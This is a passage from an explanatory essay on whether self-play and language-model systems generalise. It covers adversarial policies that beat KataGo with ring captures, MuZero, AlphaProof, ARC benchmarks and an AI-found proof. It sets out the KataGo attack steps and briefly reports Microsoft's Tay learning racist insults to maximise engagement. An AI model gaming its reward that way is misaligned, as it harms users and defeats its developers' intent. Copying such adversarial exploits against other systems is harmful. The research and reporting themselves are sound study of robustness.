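Chess and Go programs meet a wider range of situations than any of these, and an opponent can steer them into rare ones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo's training and its method of choosing moves are much like AlphaZero's.

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Players therefore have to track how many liberties each group has left.

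Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, using AlphaZero's method with one main change. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the parameters. The training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which a simple hand-written rule prevented. They then trained another one, which found a more serious weakness:

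1. The adversary places a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones join up into a closed ring.
2. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. The adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it. In one game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. The adversary began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring with an easy move until move 189. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

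The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any person. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations a move, which would take over an hour a move on good home hardware. Yet the adversary is a poor player, and a novice on the research team beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, studied the adversary's games and learned to copy its method without a computer's help. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* reported that he won 14 of 15 games. He also beat a KataGo program after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received two free stones when he played KataGo in July 2026. According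 to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he won 2–1, and people in the Go world had thought beforehand that even one win would be a success.

### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on the forum essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so information mostly moves across the board from each point to its neighbours, one layer at a time. An easy way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total from one neighbour and pass the sum to the next. This works for a line of stones, even one with branches, but in a ring the total comes back to where it started and keeps growing. A ring with five liberties would seem to have ten after two circuits and fifteen after three, so a group in great danger would look safe.

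A correct method must track which points it has already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training did little to reward learning this method. He was more than 70% confident that this was roughly the cause.

If Wu is right, KataGo made the same kind of mistake as Marcus's small networks, which learned to copy even numbers and then failed on odd ones. The correct way of counting and an easier one give the same result for almost every group in self-play, and gradient descent found the easier one. Self-play did not expose the error because neither side had learned to exploit it.

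Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that the ring matters. They changed one or two stones in positions with a ring so that the ring no longer closed, but kept the best move and the number of liberties the same. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. KataGo even receives some liberty counts as inputs, which its programmers added because of earlier mistakes with very large groups.

Convolution is not essential to this weakness, however. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which distant points can exchange information directly. It played at a professional level, but an adversary still beat it with rings in 78% of games. The original adversary also won a few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs it had not trained against. All these programs learned from AlphaZero-style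 self-play, so the most likely common cause is that self-play produces too few rings.

Search should help, because it can follow the moves up to the capture, and it did help against an early version of the adversary. In ten positions where KataGo had chosen the losing move with 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the finished adversary had learned to set up the capture further in advance, and in five positions from its games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion simulations. A search guided by a network runs few simulations on threats that the network rates as negligible.

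### Attempts to fix KataGo

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. Within months, the original adversary could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. One was the vision transformer. For the other, in each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. For each program, the table gives the share of games won by an adversary that used rings and had trained against that program or a close relative.

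| Program | At 4,096 simulations a move | At 65,536 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The nine rounds of training made KataGo very good against the adversaries it had already played, but the last adversary still beat it often. The training also seems to have weakened its ordinary play, since the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the trained version. The rings that beat each version differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against all the rings in the same way.

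Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. Go forbids moves that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary got KataGo to give up two stones where a player could normally recapture at once but this rule prevented it. This worked in 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, though less often when KataGo searched more. Wu reported in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, that the network's outputs in these positions did not vary with the version of the repetition rule in force, although the network receives the rule as an input. The rule changes the right move so rarely that a network can ignore it and be right almost all the time.

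Programmers have fixed some older weaknesses by hand. In a "ladder", one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome depends on stones at the far side. Beginners learn about ladders early, but self-taught programs often misjudged them. KataGo's programmers added code that works out ladders and gives the network the answer. That fits Marcus's case for building in knowledge, but it works only when someone already knows about the weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed ladders and attacks on KataGo as examples of flaws in self-taught programs.

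### A missing concept or an ordinary weakness?

In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus took Pelrine's wins as evidence that we can never be sure a deep learning system will extend what it knows to new circumstances. On this view, KataGo had a procedure that usually gives the same answers as the concept of a liberty would, but it never had the concept itself.

Alternatively, KataGo's weakness may be nothing special. Go is too complicated for any player to play perfectly, so all players have weaknesses, and someone who can practise for long enough against an unchanging copy of them will find those weaknesses. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagined training a program on millions of games against a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The program might well find a way to beat him, but we wouldn't conclude that he lacked the concepts of chess. Wu took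 a middle position in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, describing strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

The two views predict different mistakes. A player limited only by how much it can calculate should go wrong in difficult positions. But Tseng and colleagues point out that KataGo went wrong in positions that amateurs get right virtually every time. They propose that a program fails if a person of ordinary skill could take over at any point and reliably do much better, and every program they tested failed by this standard.

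This supports the missing-concept explanation, but the comparison is somewhat biased against KataGo because nobody has searched for human weaknesses in the same way. Researchers can't play a million games against a person and erase the person's memory after each one. But they could train a network to imitate strong players closely, train an adversary against it, and then try the winning plan on the players themselves. If professionals lost repeatedly in positions that were simple once explained, the case for an ordinary weakness would be much stronger. People also learn during a match, so the test should give both the professionals and KataGo a chance to adapt.

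A better test is whether a system trained to correct one mistake also avoids similar ones. Someone who understands why a ring is in danger can defend rings of any size, anywhere on the board. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its new training games but then lost to slightly different ones. Wu replies that fights around rings vary enormously and KataGo had seen too few of them. Researchers could check this by training KataGo on many kinds of ring and leaving some out. If it defended the omitted kinds as well as the others, it would have learned the general idea, though later than people do. If it needed examples of each kind, the sceptics would be right about rings.

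So far the evidence favours the explanation that the networks lack a concept, at least for rings and the repetition rule. It doesn't show that a network could never learn either one, and the CoinRun networks improved a great deal with more varied training. But the third premise still holds in a weaker form. A network can evaluate an enormous number of new positions correctly by using a shortcut that worked in training, and no ordinary match will reveal where the shortcut fails.

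## Self-play beyond games with known rules

KataGo had serious weaknesses even though a Go program can practise against itself as often as its programmers have the computing power for. Most problems outside games don't allow practice on that scale. Critics of AlphaZero argued that this made its success a poor guide to how well the method would work on other problems.

### The closed-world objection

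In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that AlphaZero's ideas "generalize readily" and called games "a very, very unusual thing". Chelsea Finn, who was training robot arms at Berkeley, said that all the famous results came from settings a computer can simulate perfectly. A robot arm can learn some basic physics in a simulator, but the simulator misses the details of how surfaces touch, so an arm learning to screw on a bottle cap also has to practise on real bottles. Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon, said that most real-world strategic situations involve hidden information, whereas chess players can see the whole board.

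Chess also has an obvious score. For a self-driving car, somebody has to choose a number that balances speed, the law and the safety of everyone nearby. A poor choice can lead to harmful behaviour. In 2016 Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter with the aim of engaging people, and withdrew it within a day because it had learned to attract engagement with racist insults.

Andrey Kurenkov, an AI researcher, made a similar case in *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018). Go involves no chance or hidden information, takes little compute to simulate, and is easy to score. He thought its only real difficulty was the huge number of possible moves. He expected learning and self-play to lead further than Deep Blue's handwritten rules had, but he wrote that even the video game Dota 2 was "far beyond our grasp right now".

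According to this objection, a network can learn a great deal from unlimited practice and a clear score, but the world usually offers neither. Parts of the objection were soon shown to be wrong. Brown's program Libratus had already beaten four professional poker players in January 2017, although it learned by self-play without a neural network. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, list Dota 2, StarCraft II and Stratego among the games in which self-play has since equalled or exceeded human performance. StarCraft II hides most of the map from each player, and Stratego hides the identity of the opponent's pieces. So hidden information and very long games did not prevent self-play from succeeding, but all these programs practised in an exact copy of the game they would play.

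### MuZero's learned model

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta that there was "a huge difference" between a perfect model of an environment and one estimated from data. DeepMind soon measured that difference. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's tree search but no longer uses the rules of the game to work out what each move in the search would do. It learns three functions instead:

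1. The representation function h turns the observations so far into a collection of numbers called the hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
2. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
3. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, like AlphaZero's network: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

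Suppose MuZero is considering a knight move and a pawn capture in reply. It uses h once to encode the current board as a hidden state. It then applies g to that hidden state and the knight move, and again to the result and the pawn capture, without a program moving the pieces on a simulated board. Finally, f evaluates the last hidden state.

In training, MuZero starts from a position in a game it has really played and feeds g the next five moves of that game. After each move, it compares its predictions with the search's visit shares π, the final result z and the reward u from the real game. For board games, the loss is

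Σₖ [(uₜ₊ₖ − rᵏ)² + (zₜ₊ₖ − vᵏ)² − πₜ₊ₖ · log pᵏ] + c‖θ‖²

where k runs from 0 to 5. Gradient descent adjusts all three functions together. Nothing in this loss requires the hidden state to record where the pieces are. It only has to contain whatever helps to predict good moves, results and rewards, so in a video game the model can ignore scenery that has no effect on the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a somewhat smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games, giving it the screen images and its own recent actions. Its median score was 2,041%, where 100% is a human tester's performance. The best earlier system, R2D2, did not plan with a model. Its median was 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the 57 games.

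The learned model was more useful in Go than in Atari. MuZero had trained on Go with searches of about a tenth of a second, yet in searches of up to ten seconds its learned model worked as well as the exact rules AlphaZero uses. In Atari, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at about 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model. The difference Bengio described had almost disappeared in Go, which has simple rules, but was still noticeable in Atari's visually complicated games.

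MuZero learned what moves do by making them. This also weakens one possible defence of Judea Pearl's objection, which is that AlphaZero was given its causal model in the rules of chess. MuZero's model is narrower than a person's, though, because it covers only the consequences that matter for a single goal. The model may accurately predict who will win after an exchange of pieces without containing any usable record of which pieces are left.

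### What MuZero still received

The claim that MuZero learned without the rules is true of its search, except that the environment still supplied the legal moves in the current position.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a move in the search | Supplied by the rules | Learned |
| Legal moves in the current position | Supplied by the rules | Supplied by the environment |
| Legal moves later in the search | Supplied by the rules | No list; the network learns to avoid moves that never occur |
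| End of the game in the search | Supplied by the rules | No signal; the network learns to keep predicting the same value |
| Result of a real game | Supplied by the rules | Supplied by the environment |

MuZero also needed an enormous amount of practice in the real game. The main Atari version used 20 billion frames for each game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A second version reused old games by searching them again with its latest network. It needed only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, but its median score was much lower, at 731%.

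This would be a serious obstacle in François Chollet's example of launching a rocket. MuZero's method doesn't require anyone to write the physics into the search, but someone would still have to launch rockets or build a simulator for the program to practise in.

The original MuZero also assumed that an action always has the same effect, and it did not address games with hidden information. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites later extensions to environments with chance events and to video compression. Compression is a practical task, but it suits this kind of learning because a computer can compress a video many times and measure the size and quality of each result.

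### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Mathematics is far broader than any board game, and it has an exact way to check success. In a language called Lean, people can write a proof in such detail that a program verifies every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean much as AlphaZero used the rules of chess:

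1. Lean displays the current assumptions and what remains to be proved.
2. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics, which are short commands that each carry out a step of the proof. It also estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
3. A tree search tries the suggestions. Lean carries out the valid ones and rejects the rest.
4. The attempt succeeds when nothing remains to be proved and Lean accepts the complete proof.

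Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof of seven tactics scores −7. When a problem splits into parts, only the longest part counts. Parts of two and eight tactics score −8, while two parts of five tactics score −5, which encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly.

AlphaProof has no opponent, so it doesn't learn by self-play in the strict sense. It also needed a supply of problems, whereas every chess game starts from the same position and play generates the rest. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of these didn't have to be faithful translations, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and could practise even on a mistranslated statement.

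Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof started from human work. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics and then on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The main stage of learning by trial and error took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also kept training after receiving the problem. It generated variants, such as simpler or more general versions, trained on those, and returned to the original. The table gives its results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Hubert and colleagues kept the test problems out of training, and the Olympiad set excludes geometry.

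| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

These results bear on the premise that networks generalise only near their examples. The first row is good evidence of generalisation, since AlphaProof solved a third of the unseen Olympiad problems with two minutes on one chip. But the gains from variants suggest that nearby examples still help a great deal. AlphaProof could generate such examples and check its own answers to them, so it could partly overcome the limitation without a network that generalises further, though only where there is a checker.

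Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. Each problem is worth seven points, so they scored 28 out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. It did not solve either of the combinatorics problems.

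AlphaProof had help and time that contestants don't get. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the language model Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones before concentrating on the rest. Each solution took two to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

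AlphaProof showed that AlphaZero's combination of search and learning could work in a field with no fixed list of moves, provided that a program could check the outcome. When *Nature* published the method in November 2025, Hubert and colleagues cautioned that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research mathematicians also invent new ones and judge which are interesting. AI systems have since gone beyond competition mathematics and solved famous open problems.

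### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton think the same approach can go much further. They accept much of the closed-world objection, writing that agents like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap" between simulations with precisely defined rewards and the open-ended problems of reality. Language models gained breadth by learning from human text instead, but Silver and Sutton argue that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. Their main example of an alternative is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

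Silver and Sutton want future agents to learn from long streams of their own actions and observations, and to get their rewards from the consequences. Developers often train language models on ratings from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe, whereas Silver and Sutton would have somebody bake the cake and report how it tasted. If raters only reward ideas they already recognise as good, the system can't learn a better idea that they underrate.

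No single measurement would suit every task, so they propose a second neural network that chooses the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, this network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for a user who wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The agent would try to raise that reward, and the network would gradually adjust its choice of measurements according to how satisfied the user was. The agent could also learn to predict how its advice would change the user's heart rate or sleep, and plan with those predictions as MuZero plans with its model.

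Silver and Sutton sketch a system but do not report results from it. They are right that the world is full of things to measure, but a measurement that is slow, noisy or only loosely related to the goal is much less useful than a checker.

### Tasks without a checker

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The pattern fits AlphaZero and AlphaProof well, though nobody has measured it precisely enough to justify "proportional". *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes rapid progress on code, mathematics and web search, where a system can generate an answer, check it and try again, and contrasts these with tasks that are hard or expensive to check.

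A fitness adviser shows the difficulty. Suppose that one exercise plan lowers people's resting heart rate by one beat a minute more than another over a month, and that individual results vary with a standard deviation of five beats. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many people on each plan:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 1² ≈ 392

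So comparing two plans takes nearly 800 people and a month. AlphaZero played millions of chess games within hours, each with an exact result. Learned predictions could reduce the number of trials, as MuZero's do, but an agent would still need real data to find out whether those predictions were right. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this with the example of drug trials, which nobody can complete overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

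Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells training data, also says that real-world signals of success can be infrequent, delayed or hard to interpret. Even software can be only partly checked, because a program can pass all its tests and still do something nobody wanted. MIT Sloan, summarising the paper "Some Simple Economics of AGI", notes that AI systems now produce more code than people can realistically review line by line, and that companies often release it anyway.

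A fast and accurate measurement can still be the wrong reward. Tay's engagement came from real users, so it was a consequence in Silver and Sutton's sense, but it was the wrong thing to maximise. They answer that user feedback could correct such a reward over time, though they admit this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. However, feedback can correct only mistakes that users notice. Someone can tell at once that a chatbot is insulting them, but may not learn for years that a health adviser's plan was harmful.

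Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably be reinforcement learning agents, more like MuZero than language models. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he strongly disputes that they know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare.

People can make some tasks easier to check. Wei points out that a list of famous Dutch footballers would help someone verify an answer to "Name a Dutch soccer player", although a correct answer might not be on the list. Lean is a far more ambitious example. Before AlphaProof could learn from it, mathematicians and programmers had to express a large body of mathematics in a form that a computer can verify. They could do this because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. People agree much less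 on what makes a business strategy good or a law fair, so a faster checker would not be enough to turn either into a game.

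## Language models on unfamiliar puzzles and open problems

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each board game, and AlphaProof worked only on mathematics. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 accepts almost any text or image, so a single network can attempt a proof, a freelance job and a game whose rules nobody has explained. Language models are therefore the best available test of whether one trained network can find good solutions to many kinds of problem.

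### How language models learn and search

Developers start by training a network to predict text. The network receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is

−log p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If the passage is "the cat sat on the mat" and the network gave "mat" a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. At 50% the loss would be 0.69. Some tokens are hard to predict without knowing facts or doing a calculation, so training on text can teach more than grammar.

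Developers then use reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and software with automatic tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem. In one common method, each attempt gets the score

A = r − m

Here r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and m is the average of r over all attempts. If two attempts out of eight succeed, m is 0.25, so successes score 0.75 and failures −0.25. Gradient descent then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. Models trained this way often write long chains of reasoning, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again.

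An agent is a language model connected to tools by a program called a harness, which runs the model's commands and returns the results. If some software crashes, an agent might list three possible causes, test the most likely one, read the error message and move on to the next. This is a search, but the agent's next step depends mostly on what the model writes, whereas AlphaZero used a rule written by people to choose which line of play to examine next.

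### Chollet's ARC tests

In 2017 François Chollet thought that deep learning could not reason, however much data it had. Two years later he published ARC, a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system copes with tasks it has not practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is one pair from a simple puzzle of this kind, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black:

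```
G G G . G G G .        G G G . G G G .
G . G . G . . .   →    G Y G . G . . .
G G G . G G G .        G G G . G G G .
```

The rule is to colour any area that green completely encloses. The second green shape has a gap, so its inside stays black. A solver that had learned a shortcut, such as "colour a black square with green on all four sides", would get this pair right, but if the test grid contained a large closed loop with many black squares inside, it would leave them black. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles private, so memorised answers are of little use.

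Language models did very badly on ARC for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning at length, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public puzzles but not on the ones in the test. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

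Chollet and his colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. The public version of o3 scored 3% when they tested it that May. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, the games require only basic ideas such as causality and the persistence of objects, and no language or general knowledge. People can solve all of the games. A system's score also depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

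In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models from earlier in 2026. The later scores below come from its *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
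| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On ARC Prize's standard setup it scored 70.3%.

GPT-5.6 had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026 but could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3, and o3 had similar trouble when ARC-AGI-2 replaced the original puzzles. The third premise of the objection would predict this, since both models did well on a kind of puzzle that developers had worked on for years and badly on a new kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even a carefully built set of puzzles can be overfitted once training data target it. In February 2026, Chollet wrote that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise fast if the big companies targeted it and that he expected models to master it in about a year, but GPT-6 took seven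 months.

But practising on similar games doesn't reveal the rules of the private ones. A network that can work out a new game's rules during play has learned something more general than any AlphaZero network did. The results are strong evidence that networks can generalise to new rules in a familiar format, but weaker evidence that they can generalise to unfamiliar formats. Scores were low each time the format changed, and high scores came only after developers had time to train for the new one.

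### What Chollet thinks now

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed before publication, describes the result as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. ARC Prize reserves that term for a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

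ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Efficiency had been central to Chollet's case against deep learning, as in his rocket example. Astra needed a vast amount of training before it played these games, but it learned each new game from very little experience.

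Chollet has therefore dropped the claim that such systems can't reason about new problems, but he still denies that they learn as broadly and efficiently as humans. In 2017 he predicted that future systems would assemble their own programs from loops and search routines. Astra did this when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, and wrote another program to predict where the patrols would go. It checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

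This bears on the premise that programmers must build planning in, because nobody had written a planner for that maze and the network produced one when it needed it. The network had to recognise that the game required a planner and fit it to rules it had just discovered, although a sceptic could answer that it had thousands of human-written route-finding programs in its training text to copy from. Chollet's forecast was wrong about the method, because he expected such systems to need training beyond gradient descent.

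### The Unique Games proof

Another version of the objection is that language models only recombine what people have already written. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 is a good test of this claim because specialists had spent more than 20 years looking for a proof.

The conjecture concerns problems like setting a large group of clocks to meet a list of requirements such as "clock B must be three hours ahead of clock A". If some setting meets every requirement, it is easy to find, because setting one clock determines all the clocks linked to it. Finding a good setting is much harder when a few requirements conflict with the rest. The conjecture states that, if the dials have enough hours, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists where 99% of the requirements can be met together from lists where no more than 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as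 a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The same applies to percentages even closer to 100 and 0. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation.

An unreleased OpenAI model found the proof, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Aaronson published messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and that this code was neither of the two researchers usually try.

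A code here is a way of writing an answer at greater length so that a few spot checks can expose a false one. The noise is a random change to the encoded answer. It is hard to find changes that almost never affect an honest answer but still reveal a dishonest one. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes how the new code does this by building up small quadratic formulas in many layers. In 2018, three researchers proposed a different kind of test for the same purpose but could not fit it into a full proof. Xie searched for an earlier version of the new code and found none.

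Much of the rest of the proof comes from earlier work, including a theorem by Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra, which it uses unchanged, and several other published results. People were also making progress of their own. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the AI proof led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result before OpenAI published.

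Some of the other AI proofs fit the recombination claim better. OpenAI released 372 groups of results that day, and Xie, who examined 38 of them with the help of AI, often found an established theorem applied in a new setting. For example, the proof that Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group, is not "amenable" relies on a 1983 theorem about a quite different subject. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI result, a counterexample to a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, also drew on ideas from a distant field, and that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

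Human mathematicians do much of their work by combining distant ideas, so it would be odd to count this against a machine. The claim is definite only if it means that models can't produce a central idea that was missing from the literature. In this case, that is very probably false. Xie's novelty ratings are provisional, but Moshkovitz, who knows the subject as well as almost anyone, reached the same conclusion about the code.

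Moshkovitz was much less impressed by the write-up. She called it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and said its citations were often irrelevant. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but there is no comparable program for checking readability.

### Wrong answers to easy questions

Models that can prove such theorems still make mistakes on questions that most people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 sets of four closely related questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times, without tools, and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

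If a model got a question right c times out of six, its estimated chance of getting four out of four is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one in three. A single mistake therefore cuts the model's score on the whole set by two thirds.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
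| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Requiring 16 right answers in a row is a severe standard. People who answered one question from each set were right 90.8% of the time, and nobody tested whether they could get 16 in a row. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of their test models had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on a random selection of easy questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread evenly, its 97.8% accuracy would have given it only about a 70% chance of 16 right answers. It actually managed this 92.4% of the time, so most of its mistakes fell on a small number of questions.

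These failures mostly don't resemble KataGo's trouble with rings, where the network seemed to lack a concept. A model that lacked the concept behind a set should fail several of its four questions. But in most sets where any of the top 12 models failed, only one question caused failures. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, though all four used the same logic. Something about the particular wording or picture seems to have misled them.

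About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by miscounting or misjudging a position. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose crucial detail had been changed. Critics of pattern matching would expect this mistake. It is a real weakness, but it accounts for fewer than one in 100 of all the answers in the experiment, so it is a poor description of how the models usually behave.

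### Tasks that are hard to check

Most of the successes so far came on tasks whose results can be checked exactly. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Human judges decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra had almost perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's games.

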